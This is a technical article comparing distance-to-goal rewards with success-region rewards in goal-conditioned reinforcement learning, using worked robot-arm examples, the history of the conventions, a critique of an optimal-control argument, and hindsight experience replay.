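# Distance-to-goal rewards versus success-region rewards in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning

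## What are distance rewards and success-region rewards?

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as the software that controls a robot, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the agent also receives a goal, such as a point that a robot arm must touch, and the goal may change from one attempt to the next. There are two common ways to turn "reach the goal" into a numerical reward. A distance reward falls with every increase in distance from the goal; the usual examples are the negative of the distance and the negative of its square. A success-region reward depends only on whether the agent is inside the success region, the set of states that count as reaching the goal.

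An agent that sits exactly on its goal earns the maximum under either rule. The differences concern everything short of that.

### A fingertip and a point

The Farama Foundation's *Reacher*, the documentation of a widely used simulated task, describes a robot arm with two joints that must bring its fingertip to a target point. Every 0.02 seconds, the agent observes the state, which includes the angles and velocities of the joints and the position of the target. It then picks an action, which in this task is two torques, one for each joint. The simulator computes the next state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. An episode is one run from start to finish, which in this task lasts 50 steps, or one second.

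What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards over the episode:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much weight later rewards get. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one, and at γ = 1 it counts in full. The value function V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy. A state with a higher reward can easily have a lower value. For example, a fingertip 6 cm from the mark but stuck behind a post has a higher distance reward than one 20 cm away with a clear path, but probably a lower value.

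A goal-conditioned policy π(a | s, g) takes both the state s and the goal g as inputs, so one trained policy can be used for every point the arm might have to touch. The value function likewise becomes V(s, g). A state contains information that a goal does not, so the designer also needs a map φ from states to goals. For the arm, φ(s) is the fingertip's position in state s, without the joint angles and velocities. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained an arm to push a box, using a map that kept the box's position and ignored the gripper. The distance to the goal is then d(φ(s), g), usually measured in a straight line, and the tolerance ε is the largest distance that still counts as success. *Reach*, the Farama Foundation's documentation of a similar task for a seven-jointed arm, gives ε as 5 cm.

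The success region contains every state in which the fingertip lies within a small disc around the mark on the table, at any speed and with the elbow bent either way. An arm that sweeps across the mark at full speed is inside the region while it passes. *Leveraging Sequentiality in Reinforcement Learning from a Single Demonstration* (2022) points out that, as a result, some states that achieve one goal leave the agent unable to reach the next.

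### The formulas

Here d stands for d(φ(s), g), and ε is 5 cm. The table gives the reward for one step when the fingertip is 20 cm, 6 cm or 2 cm from the goal, with distances in centimetres.

| Reward | Formula | 20 cm | 6 cm | 2 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | −d | −20 | −6 | −2 |
| Squared distance | −d² | −400 | −36 | −4 |
| 0/1 region | 1 if d ≤ ε, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −1/0 region | 0 if d ≤ ε, otherwise −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
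| Minimum-time | −1 per step until d ≤ ε, where the episode ends | −1 | −1 | episode over |
| Distance beyond the tolerance | −max(0, d − ε) | −15 | −1 | 0 |

The two distance rewards rank positions in the same order but differ in how much they change with distance. Moving from 20 cm to 19 cm improves −d by 1 and −d² by 39, while moving from 2 cm to 1 cm improves −d by 1 and −d² by only 3. The squared version therefore penalises large misses heavily, and its slope is much gentler near the goal than far from it.

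The choice of length unit can change how policies rank only if the reward has another term besides distance. With distance alone, changing the unit multiplies every reward by the same positive number, which leaves the ranking unchanged. In *Reacher*, the reward is minus the distance in metres, minus 0.1 times the squared size of the action. Measuring distance in centimetres without adjusting the action penalty would make the distance term a hundred times larger relative to that penalty.

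The 0/1 and −1/0 region rewards differ by 1 at every step. In fixed-length episodes, this shifts every policy's return by the same constant, so both rewards rank policies identically. *Bidirectional Voronoi-biased Exploration Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning* (Pfammatter, Qu et al., 2026) uses the 0/1 form with a fixed length and divides the return by the number of steps, which gives the fraction of the episode the agent spent at the goal. A fingertip that is outside the region for the first 10 of 50 steps and then stays inside scores 0.8. Under the −1/0 form, without discounting, the same episode has a return of −10.

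### Four separate choices

Distance rewards and success-region rewards differ in whether the target is a point or a region and, separately, in whether the reward is dense or sparse. People often describe the choice between them as one between dense and sparse rewards, which covers only the second difference. A dense reward differs between most states, while a sparse one is constant except at a few. The distance reward −d is dense and has its maximum at a single point, while the 0/1 success-region reward is sparse and has its maximum across a region.

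The last row of the table, −max(0, d − ε), is the clearest hybrid. Outside the region it is dense, since every centimetre of progress raises it, so it guides the agent towards the region from afar. Inside the region it is flat, so a fingertip at 4 cm and a fingertip at 2 cm both get zero. It fits neither definition above, because a distance reward would distinguish 4 cm from 2 cm and a success-region reward would treat 20 cm and 6 cm the same. *Keeping Your Distance* (Trott, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) uses another hybrid, which is 1 inside the region and −d outside it, with a jump at the edge. Other designs make the edge gradual.

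A sparse reward can also be combined with a point target. Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate their method with a puzzle whose state is a string of bits. Each action flips one bit, and the reward is −1 until the string matches the target exactly. This works because the puzzle has a finite number of states. A robot's fingertip moving through continuous space will practically never land on an exact point, so a sparse reward for a robot needs some tolerance. This is probably why sparse rewards and success regions appear together so often that people mistake them for the same thing.

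A third choice is whether the episode ends on success. The 0/1 and −1/0 rewards are interchangeable when episodes have a fixed length, but not when they end on success. Suppose the agent receives 1 on entering the region and the episode stops there. Without discounting, the return is 1 whether the agent arrives at step 10 or step 40, so it has no incentive to arrive sooner. With a discount factor of 0.99, the returns are about 0.90 and 0.67, which favors the earlier arrival. The −1/0 reward becomes the minimum-time reward when the episode ends on success. It favors the earlier arrival even without discounting, since the returns are −10 and −40.

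Ending the episode also removes any reason to stay at the goal, or to arrive in a state from which staying is possible. It changes distance rewards too. If the agent receives −d at every step and the episode ends when it comes within 5 cm of the goal, it cannot increase its reward by closing the last 5 cm. The target is then in effect a region, even though the reward appears to require reaching the goal exactly.

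The fourth choice is when during the episode to penalize distance. Suppose a post stands between the fingertip and the mark, and the episode lasts four steps. One path runs up against the post, at distances of 10, 8, 8 and 8 cm from the mark, and the other goes around it, at 16, 20, 10 and 2 cm. If the reward penalizes distance at every step, the penalties total 34 and 48, so getting stuck is the better policy. If it penalizes only the final distance, the penalties are 8 and 2, so going around is better. Going around would also be better under the per-step penalty if the episode lasted three more steps and the fingertip stayed where each path ended. Trott and colleagues mostly use end-of-episode rewards.

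Published comparisons of rewards seldom change one thing at a time. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions of a two-jointed reaching task. The "guiding" reward is 1 inside the target and minus the distance to the target outside it. The "contact" reward is 1 inside and 0 outside. Both versions use episodes of 1,000 steps, so they differ only in the reward outside the target. The third version, "minimum-time", gives −1 per step and ends the episode when the fingertip reaches the target with near-zero velocity. Switching from contact to minimum-time therefore also changes when the episode ends and what counts as success, because a fast-moving fingertip inside the target no longer qualifies. None of the three versions uses a pure distance reward.

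The criterion researchers use to judge success does not have to appear in the reward, so a success rate measured at some tolerance is not evidence that the agent trained on a success-region reward. For example, in one task of the JaxGCRL benchmark, a simulated four-legged robot succeeds when its torso comes within 0.5 units of the goal. But according to *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026), its default reward combines speed towards the goal, a bonus for a healthy pose and a penalty on control.

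### Where the conventions came from

The minimum-time idea is the oldest of these in goal-conditioned learning. *Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993) introduced DG-learning, an algorithm for goals that change while the agent is acting. Kaelbling's companion paper, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, defines the learned quantity, DG(s, a, g), as the expected number of steps from situation s to goal g if the agent starts with action a and acts optimally afterwards. It is 0 if s is the goal. Otherwise it is 1 plus the expected DG of the best action in the next situation. The agent picks the action with the smallest DG. Apart from the sign, this is the value function of a minimum-time reward without discounting, and the target is a single situation. In such work, "distance" means the number of steps remaining, which can be very different from physical distance when an obstacle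 is in the way.

Kaelbling also describes the convention then common in other work, which gives a positive reward at the goal and zero elsewhere, with a discount factor to make earlier arrival worth more. Each movement is informative about every goal, so Kaelbling's algorithm could update its estimates for all goals after each step. It learned to reach changing goals with about a tenth of the data that ordinary Q-learning needed.

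DG-learning stored its estimates in a table with one entry for each combination of state, action and goal. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, replaced the table with a single trained function V(s, g) that can also estimate values for goals it wasn't trained on. Their framework allows continuous regions as goals, but in their grid-world experiments a goal was generally a single state. The agent received a reward of 1 on entering that state, and the discount factor dropped to zero there, which has the same effect on the value as ending the episode.

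The tolerance became standard with work on robot arms. Andrychowicz and colleagues gave a reward of −1 at every step where the object was farther than ε from its target, and 0 otherwise. They made this sparse reward usable through hindsight relabelling, which reuses a failed attempt as a success at reaching the state the agent did reach. A year later, Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, released a suite of simulated arm and hand tasks that all used the same −1/0 reward. It is still the default in the current version of *Reach*, where a user who wants minus the distance as the reward has to select the "Dense" variant. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Density-based Curriculum for Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Rewards*, use the same formula to define the sparse setting.

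Tasks described as sparse-reward goal reaching differ in their reward values and in when an episode ends. *Reach* ends every episode after 50 steps, even if the agent reaches the goal sooner. *DISCOVER* (2025), a method for choosing training goals, gives −1 per step outside the success region and ends the episode on arrival, which makes it a minimum-time task. Pfammatter and colleagues give a reward of 1 for every step at the goal and let the episode continue. Distance rewards mostly appear in the literature as a remedy for sparse rewards. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), calls the reward for achieving the goal extremely sparse and inefficient for training, and offers minus the distance as the alternative. It treats this as reward shaping, which adds reward terms to guide learning beyond those that define the task. But replacing one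 reward with the other also changes which behaviour is best.

### Why the choice matters

Suppose the fingertip settles 1 cm from the mark and stays there for 50 steps. With −d as the reward, the agent loses 50 and can avoid this loss only by removing the offset. With a success-region reward and a 5 cm tolerance, the agent loses nothing, so the reward gives it no incentive to correct the offset.

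A 1 cm offset from the goal is harmless when pressing a large button but a failure when inserting a plug. A success-region reward requires the designer to decide in advance how much error to tolerate. Plappert and colleagues set the tolerance at 5 cm for an arm moving a box, and at an average of 1 cm per fingertip for a robot hand that must place all five. A distance reward has no such tolerance, so it penalizes every deviation, including those that don't affect the task. But a success region introduces an arbitrary cutoff. With ε at 5 cm, a fingertip 4.9 cm from the goal earns full reward, while one 5.1 cm away earns the same as one on the far side of the table.

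## When do the two rewards prefer different behaviour?

Even an agent that always found the best policy for its reward would sometimes behave differently under the two rewards. Suppose a robot gripper succeeds when it is within 5 cm of a mark. Under policy A, the gripper stays 6 cm from the mark for the whole episode. Under policy B, it spends 10 steps on a detour 1 m from the mark and then stays 2 cm from it.

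In a 50-step episode, A's distance penalties total 50 × 0.06 = 3.0, and B's total 10 × 1 + 40 × 0.02 = 10.8. The distance reward therefore ranks A higher, even though A never succeeds. The 0/1 region reward gives A 0 and B 40. The table covers some other rewards, without discounting and with distances in metres.

| Reward | A, 50 steps | B, 50 steps | B ranks higher in episodes longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
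| Distance, every step | −3.0 | −10.8 | 245 steps |
| Squared distance, every step | −0.18 | −10.02 | 3,123 steps |
| Distance beyond the tolerance, every step | −0.5 | −9.5 | 950 steps |
| Distance, final step only | −0.06 | −0.02 | 10 steps |
| 0/1 region | 0 | 40 | 10 steps |
| Minimum-time | −50 | −10 | 10 steps |

B's detour leaves it 9.4 behind A in total reward after the first 10 steps. B then gains 0.04 on A at every step, so it catches up after another 235 steps, or 245 in all.

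The two rewards disagree because the distance reward penalizes distance at every step, not because one targets a point and the other a region. A reward that penalizes only distance beyond the tolerance has a region as its target, yet it ranks A first for even longer than the plain distance reward does, because A's penalty shrinks to 1 cm per step. Penalizing distance only at the final step keeps the point target but ranks B first.

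### What each return depends on

Summed distance depends on the whole path. If B's detour took it 2 m away instead of 1 m, its penalty would nearly double, even if it arrived at the same time. The region return depends only on when the agent is inside the region, so an agent that arrives after k steps of a T-step episode and stays gets a return of T − k by any route.

A longer episode does not always make the two rewards agree. Suppose two routes both end exactly at the goal, one after 10 steps at a distance of 1 m and the other after 15 steps at 30 cm. The distance penalties total 10 and 4.5, so the distance reward favours the slower route, while the region reward favours the quicker one by 5 steps. These differences stay the same however long the episode lasts.

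How the success-region reward ranks the two policies depends on the tolerance ε. When ε is 7 cm, policy A is inside the region from the start and scores 50, while policy B scores 40. At 1 cm, both score 0.

Under the distance reward, discounting favours A because it gives later rewards less weight. In an episode that never ends, with γ = 0.99, A's return is −6.0 and B's is −11.4. B's return is higher only when γ exceeds about 0.9958. This threshold is consistent with the undiscounted result, since a discount factor of γ acts roughly like an episode of 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is about 240 steps at γ = 0.9958. Under the 0/1 region reward, B ranks higher at any positive discount factor because A earns nothing.

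### Reaching probability, arrival time and return

Researchers describe goal reaching as maximising return, maximising the probability of reaching the goal, or arriving as soon as possible. These objectives often coincide for success-region rewards, but only under certain conditions.

Let τ be the number of steps the agent spends outside the region before it arrives. With no limit on episode length, the discounted returns are:

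- 0/1 reward, episode ends on arrival: γ^τ
- minimum-time reward: −(1 − γ^τ)/(1 − γ)
- 0/1 reward, episode continues and the agent stays inside: γ^τ/(1 − γ)

All three returns increase linearly with γ^τ, which is taken to be 0 if the agent never arrives, so they all rank policies by the expected value of γ^τ. Learning can still take much longer with one reward than with another, and *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) notes this for the two whose episodes end on arrival.

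The third return belongs on the list only if the agent can stay in the region once it arrives. If it can't, the best behaviour depends on whether the episode ends on arrival, as the ICLR blog post *Learning to Maximize Rewards via Reaching Goals* also points out.

The expected value of γ^τ mixes reliability with speed. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two for episodes of limited length. If p is the probability of success and L the average number of steps before arrival in successful attempts, then for γ close to 1

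expected γ^τ ≈ p × (1 − (1 − γ)L).

As γ approaches 1, the return approaches the success probability p, so the most reliable policy has the highest return, and speed matters only between equally reliable policies. For any finite set of policies, this order provably holds whenever γ is above some threshold below 1. Below the threshold, a faster but less reliable policy can have the higher return. Suppose a risky route takes 10 steps and works 90% of the time, while a safe route takes 20 steps and always works. The safe route has the higher return only if γ exceeds about 0.9895. At γ = 0.98, the returns are 0.74 for the risky route and 0.67 for the safe one.

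Ayoub and colleagues applied this to language models that solve mathematics problems, where each token of reasoning (a word or part of one) is a step and a correct answer is the goal. Discounting shortened Qwen2.5 7B's answers by 22% on a school-level test and left its accuracy at 91%. When they varied the strength of discounting on a smaller model, stronger discounting shortened answers further but could reduce accuracy, as the theory predicts.

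Without discounting, the two rewards can rank policies differently. If the episode ends on arrival, the expected return is the probability of success under the 0/1 reward and minus the expected number of steps under the minimum-time reward. *Search on the Replay Buffer* (2019) uses the latter to estimate the length of the shortest path between two states. The expected number of steps is finite only if the agent is certain to reach the goal. In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012) study tasks where every policy risks entering a state from which the goal is unreachable. Every policy then takes infinitely many steps in expectation, so the minimum-time reward ranks them all equally. They propose either giving failure a finite penalty, or maximising the probability of success first and then choosing the fastest policy among those that tie. Both methods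 give the same answer when the penalty is large enough.

A limit on episode length sets a penalty for failure, perhaps without the designer noticing. With a limit of 50 steps, a failed attempt counts as 50 steps under the minimum-time reward. The risky route above then takes 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 50 = 14 steps on average, compared with 20 for the safe route. The safe route scores better only if the limit is above 110 steps.

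"Probability of reaching the goal" can also mean the probability of finding the agent at the goal at a randomly chosen future moment, with earlier moments more likely, rather than the probability of ever getting there. *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned RL Algorithms and Research* (2024) uses this meaning. It sets the reward in proportion to the probability that the next state is the goal, so the value equals this discounted probability. Over 50 steps, a gripper that always passes through the goal region for a single step scores 1 under the 0/1 reward. One that arrives after 10 steps only half the time, but then stays, scores 20 on average. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) makes the same distinction: the value measures expected steps if episodes end at the goal, and the density of future states if they do not.

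A reaching probability can even represent the distance reward. The construction in ICLR Blogposts rescales any reward to lie between 0 and 1 and ends the episode with probability 1 − γ at each step. An episode that ends at a step with reward r counts as a success with probability r. The overall probability of success then equals the original discounted return, up to rescaling. With 1 − d as the rescaled reward and γ = 0.99, policy A succeeds with probability 0.94 and policy B with probability 0.89. Which policy maximises the probability of success therefore depends on how success is defined.

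### The argument from optimal control

Lawrence and Mesbah (2025), in *Why Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Works*, offer a general explanation of why distance rewards can do worse. They place the goal at zero, so that ‖xₜ‖ is the distance from it at step t, and compare two quantities to maximise:

- classic: exp(−½ Σ γᵗ‖xₜ‖²)
- goal-oriented: Σ γᵗ exp(−½‖xₜ‖²)

The goal-oriented objective adds up a bell-shaped reward from each step, which peaks at 1 at the goal and is near 0 far away. The classic objective penalises the summed squared distance to the goal. Taking the exponential of this objective does not change which path scores highest, but it turns the sum into a product of the same bell-shaped rewards, with later ones counting for less. A single step far from the goal brings this product close to zero but barely affects the goal-oriented sum.

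Suppose the agent starts far from the goal and reaches it after T steps. Lawrence and Mesbah point out that the classic objective is then close to zero and depends on the starting state, while the goal-oriented one is about γᵀ/(1 − γ) and depends on T. The goal-oriented value matches the region return above. Their point about the classic objective is weaker than it looks, because the squared distance inside the exponential still separates a good path from a bad one, so scores close to zero can still rank policies.

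Their Theorem 1 states the relation for a system with random disturbances. Let pₜ be the probability density of the next state at the goal, given the current state and action. If this density is bounded, then for any policy and any γ between 0 and 1,

(1 − γ) E[Σ γᵗ log pₜ] ≤ log( (1 − γ) E[Σ γᵗ pₜ] ).

With normally distributed disturbances, log pₜ is a constant minus half a squared distance, so the left side is the classic objective. The proof takes three steps:

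1. The weights (1 − γ)γᵗ are positive and add up to 1, so each side contains a weighted average over time.
2. The logarithm curves downwards, and for any such function the average of the logs is at most the log of the average. This is Jensen's inequality, and here it applies to the steps within one run.
3. Applying it again to the average over random runs gives the theorem.

For example, take two equally weighted steps with densities 1 and 0.01. The average of their logs is log 0.1, while the log of their average is log 0.505. The two sides are equal only if the density is the same at every step, which is why Lawrence and Mesbah say that equality needs a constant trajectory. An agent that starts far from the goal and ends close to it cannot have a constant trajectory. They conclude that the objectives agree near the goal but are otherwise fundamentally different.

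The inequality guarantees less than this conclusion suggests. It sets a floor on a policy's goal-oriented score, so a policy with a good classic score must also have a reasonable goal-oriented one. But the floor can be useless, as policies A and B show. Take a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 cm and average over 50 steps without discounting, which the theorem also allows. A's trajectory is constant, so its floor and its actual goal-oriented score are both 0.49. B's average goal-oriented reward is 0.74, but the floor from its classic score is only about 10⁻¹⁷. The two objectives can therefore rank policies differently. The inequality alone does not prove that their best policies differ in any given task, since two scores can be unequal for every policy and still be highest for the same one.

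A corollary applies the theorem to the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard controller in engineering. LQR assumes that the next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus noise, and it minimises a sum of squared distances and squared actions. Its action is always a fixed matrix times the state. According to the corollary, the best goal-oriented policy does strictly better than any LQR controller on the goal-oriented objective. The proof's argument is that no LQR controller can be optimal because the condition for the best goal-oriented action contains an exponential, which makes it a nonlinear equation.

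That inference does not hold in general. In a one-dimensional system x′ = ax + bu + noise, where the action u can take any value, the linear rule u = −(a/b)x cancels the predicted displacement at every step. This rule maximizes the goal-oriented reward and also minimizes the expected sum of squared distances. An LQR controller that also penalizes actions will use slightly smaller ones and so earn less goal-oriented reward, consistent with the corollary, but only because the goal-oriented objective does not include that penalty.

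The best policy for any objective scores at least as well on it as every other policy, so beating the LQR controller on the goal-oriented objective does not show that this objective is the right one. The LQR controller would win if policies were scored on its quadratic cost. A designer who cares about the average error throughout a movement has no reason to switch to the goal-oriented objective.

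### A bell curve is not a success region

The reward in this analysis is also not a success-region reward as defined here. It has no boundary between success and failure, its value differs between 2 cm and 4 cm from the goal, and it peaks at a single point. Lawrence and Mesbah regard the density as the true objective and the reward with a hard tolerance as an idealisation of it. But for systems without randomness, they advise designers to choose the width of the curve, which is much like choosing a tolerance.

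The width of the bell-shaped reward can change whether A or B scores higher. With a standard deviation of 5 cm, A scores 24 and B scores 37 over 50 steps, which ranks them as the region reward does. With a standard deviation of 1 m, A scores 49.9 and B scores 46.1, which ranks them as the distance reward does. A very wide bell curve is close to 1 minus a multiple of the squared distance over the relevant distances. The theorem is therefore relevant to success regions only when the curve is narrow.

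A narrow curve treats uncertain outcomes the way the region reward does. Suppose a gripper can either stop 20 cm from the mark for certain or take a gamble with equal chances of stopping exactly on the mark or 50 cm away. The distance reward favours the certain option, because the gamble's average distance is 25 cm. The region reward favours the gamble, which succeeds half the time. Close to the goal, the preferences swap. The region reward favours a certain 4 cm over an even chance of 0 or 6 cm, while the distance reward favours the gamble. *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (2015) describes this pattern for a bell-shaped cost, under which uncertain states score better than certain ones far from the target and worse near it.

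### The pendulum and reactor experiments

Lawrence and Mesbah tested their argument on a simulated double pendulum, which has two links that the controller must swing from hanging to upright and then balance. They trained neural-network policies by gradient descent through an exact model of the system, over 75 steps and with no randomness. They varied the cost, quadratic or bell-shaped, and the optimiser, which is the procedure that adjusts the network's weights. One optimiser was Adam, a common default, and the other was SOAP, a newer method. This made four policies:

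| | Quadratic cost | Bell-shaped cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | Did not stabilise the pendulum | Fleeting signs of solving the task |
| SOAP | Briefly stabilised it | Consistently stabilised it |

The bell-shaped cost gave the better result with either optimiser, but it succeeded only with SOAP. The results therefore depend on how easily the optimiser finds a solution as well as on which solution scores highest. Lawrence and Mesbah take them to show that the near-optimal goal-oriented policy is strictly better than the near-optimal classical one. That conclusion requires evidence that training with the quadratic cost came close to its optimum, and the failed swing-up suggests it may not have.

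An earlier tutorial from the same group, *A view on learning robust goal-conditioned value functions* (Lawrence, Loewen and colleagues, 2025), strengthens this doubt. It uses the same two costs for a double-pendulum swing-up, but with model predictive control, which plans a sequence of actions with a model, carries out the first one and then plans again. The controller solved the task with both costs at all three planning lengths tested (25, 75 and 300 steps), so the quadratic cost does not rule out the desired behaviour.

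Both studies used a wide bell curve. The reward is about 0.02 with both links hanging straight down and about 0.37 with both horizontal, whereas a success-region reward would be zero in both positions. Lawrence and colleagues warn that model predictive control alone may fail with a narrower curve, which represents the goal more accurately.

The second experiment used a simulated chemical reactor. The agent adjusts the inflow and the cooling to bring the concentration of a product to a target. Two properties of the reactions are uncertain, and the measurements are noisy. Lawrence and Mesbah trained six agents, one for each combination of two rewards and three training conditions:

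- In the full condition, the reactions' properties were drawn at random for each episode and then stayed fixed. The agent had to work from a set of guesses about the hidden state, called particles.
- In the partial condition, the properties changed during the episode.
- In the minimal condition, the properties were always the same and the agent saw the state directly.

The quadratic reward averaged a squared error over the particles. The goal-oriented reward was roughly the share of particles at the target, so it resembled a success region softened by the agent's uncertainty about the state. In the minimal condition, the goal-oriented reward was a bell curve instead.

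All six agents were then tested on 1,000 episodes with random fixed properties. Among the goal-oriented agents, time near the target increased from the minimal training condition to the full one, while the quadratic agents performed similarly in all three conditions. This supports the claim that the goal-oriented reward makes better use of a realistic account of uncertainty. However, "time near the target" was measured as a sum of bell-shaped rewards, so the quadratic agents were scored on the kind of reward that the goal-oriented agents were trained to maximise.

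Lawrence and colleagues compared two controllers on 50 random linear systems with 2 to 32 dimensions, measuring both time away from the goal and distance error. Both controllers used model predictive control and the same underlying quadratic cost, but one summed the cost directly and the other first turned it into a bell-shaped reward. The controller with the bell-shaped reward spent less time away from the goal, and its advantage grew with the number of dimensions. The controllers' distance errors did not differ appreciably.

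### When both rewards share an optimal policy

A policy is optimal for both rewards if it is at least as close to the goal as every other policy at every step. Such a policy earns the most at each step from any reward that never rises with distance, so it is optimal for −d, −d², the region reward at any tolerance and the bell-shaped reward at any width, whatever the discount factor or episode length. A gripper with a speed limit, no momentum and a clear straight path to the mark meets this condition by moving straight there and stopping. Obstacles often make the condition impossible to meet, because the agent must move away from the goal before it can get closer. Momentum can do the same, since the fastest approach may overshoot.

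Measuring distance in steps instead of centimetres removes the problem with obstacles. If d is the smallest number of steps to the goal and actions are deterministic, the agent can reduce d by at most 1 per step, and it does so at every step of a shortest path. Going around a post then counts as progress from the first step. *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2019) uses a learned version of this distance, the expected number of steps under the current policy. The paper argues in its appendix that an agent whose reward is the negative of this distance takes shortest paths once learning has converged, as it would under a reward of −1 per step. Designers can also add certain distance-based terms to a region reward without changing its optimal policy.

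The two rewards can share an optimal policy without being equivalent, because the region reward usually has many optimal policies. In the clear-path example, stopping 4 cm short or wandering inside the region after arrival is also optimal under the region reward, but not under the distance reward.

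## Which reward helps an agent find the goal?

Two rewards with the same optimal policy can still differ in how easily an agent finds that policy. Before training, the agent acts more or less at random. Under a region reward, every step outside the region earns the same amount, so the agent has no reason to prefer one action over another until it first enters the region. A distance reward guides the agent from the first step, but it can guide it in the wrong direction.

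In the bit-flipping puzzle of Andrychowicz and colleagues, random search quickly becomes hopeless as the string gets longer. A string of 10 bits has about a thousand possible states, and a string of 40 bits has about a trillion. With the −1/0 reward, DQN, a standard algorithm for tasks with a finite set of actions, solved the puzzle only up to 13 bits. Andrychowicz and colleagues argue that bonuses for visiting new states would not help with long strings, because there are too many states to visit. Using minus the squared distance to the goal as the reward does solve the puzzle. This reward equals minus the number of wrong bits, so every correct flip raises it by 1.

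### The wall problem

Suppose a wheeled robot stands against a long wall, and its goal is 1 m away on the other side. The nearest end of the wall is 2.4 m to the robot's side, and the goal is 2.6 m from that end. To reach the goal, the robot must first go from 1 m away from it to 2.6 m away.

If the reward penalises distance at every step, staying at the wall can be the better policy, as with policy A above. If it penalises only the final distance, going around is the best policy, but the robot may still fail to learn it. Most training algorithms make small changes to the current policy and keep those that raise the return. An episode in which the robot drifts 50 cm along the wall ends 1.12 m from the goal instead of 1 m, so the algorithm makes drifting less likely. The robot would have to get most of the way around by chance before its return improved. Staying at the wall is therefore a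 local optimum, a policy that no small change improves even though a large one would.

A distance reward can create local optima even without a wall. Trott and colleagues trained an agent to move around a 13 × 13 grid and switch pixels on or off until they matched a target picture, with the number of wrong pixels as the distance. The agent could succeed without ever increasing this distance. But early in training it switched pixels almost at random, which usually made the picture worse, so it learned to stop switching them. In a similar building task in Minecraft, an agent with a distance reward stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes.

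### Hindsight relabelling, step by step

Hindsight relabelling keeps the success-region reward but lets the agent learn from failed attempts. Suppose a robot arm must push a box 40 cm along a table, with a tolerance of 5 cm. In an episode shortened to four steps, the box travels only 20 cm.

| Step | Box position before and after | Reward if the goal is 40 cm | Reward if the goal is 20 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
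| 1 | 0 → 0 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 → 8 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 8 → 16 cm | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 → 20 cm | −1 | 0 |

The method then works as follows:

1. The agent stores each step in a replay buffer, a memory of past experience. An entry contains the state, the action, the reward, the next state and the goal of 40 cm.
2. It applies the map φ to the last state, which gives the box's final position of 20 cm. This becomes the substitute goal.
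3. It recomputes the four rewards for the substitute goal and stores a second copy of the episode with the new goal and rewards.
4. It trains on samples from both copies. Each sample moves the estimate Q(s, a, g), the return expected after action a in state s with goal g, towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′, g), where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the next action a′.

The relabelled copy is valid evidence because the goal affects which actions the agent picks but not how the box responds to them. Because the agent chose its actions while aiming for 40 cm, the training algorithm must be off-policy, which means it can learn from actions chosen by a different policy.

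The agent has now learned something about reaching 20 cm but nothing directly about 40 cm. Because its network takes the goal as an input, some of what it learned carries over to nearby goals. Later attempts may end at 28 cm and then 35 cm, so the substitute goals become harder as the agent improves.

The substitute goal can be a state other than the final one. Andrychowicz and colleagues got their best results by drawing four or eight substitute goals for each stored step at random from positions reached later in the same episode. With more than eight, performance fell because too little of the data in the buffer still used the original goals.

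With relabelling, DQN solved the bit puzzle up to 50 bits. On the simulated arm, Andrychowicz and colleagues used DDPG, a related algorithm for continuous actions. Without relabelling, DDPG could not push a box to a target, slide a puck to a target beyond the arm's reach, or lift a box to a point in the air. A bonus for rarely visited states led to some progress, but only on sliding. With relabelling, DDPG solved all three tasks almost perfectly on average over five runs.

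Relabelling helps little if the failed episodes contain nothing resembling the goal. If the arm never touches the box, every substitute goal is the box's starting position, which the agent reaches by doing nothing. This makes lifting difficult, because random movements rarely grasp a box. Andrychowicz and colleagues started half the lifting episodes with the box in the gripper. They later found that this was unnecessary if some targets lay on the table. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) dropped the starts with the box in the gripper but kept the targets in the air, and relabelling failed every time.

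Relabelling can also lead an agent to overvalue actions that reached a goal by chance. Plappert and colleagues imagine an action that moves the agent to a random state and ends the episode. In hindsight, this action looks like a perfect way to reach whichever state the agent landed in. They had not seen this cause problems in practice.

With relabelling, a sparse reward for a robot doesn't need a tolerance. In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) gave a positive reward only when the robot's observation matched the goal exactly. In 45% of the training samples, they replaced the goal with the next observation, which guaranteed a match. Their robot learned from camera images to do tasks such as pushing a rope into a given shape, and did about as well as one whose reward used the true state.

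Lin and colleagues also tested the effect of reward errors by randomly flipping the reward in a simple reaching task. The agent still learned when a large share of its successes went unrewarded, but its performance dropped sharply when failures were rewarded. This suggests that an overly strict success criterion harms learning less than an overly lax one, although a badly chosen tolerance causes errors near the edge of the success region rather than at random.

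### What happened when distance replaced the region reward

Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained the arm with rewards of the form λdᵖ − d′ᵖ, where d and d′ are the object's distances from the goal before and after the action. This is a distance reward when λ = 0 and rewards progress at each step when λ = 1. The arm did not solve any of the three tasks with any of these rewards, with or without relabelling. Minus the squared distance performed best. Rescaling the reward, capping large distances and adding a term that rewarded moving the gripper towards the object did not help.

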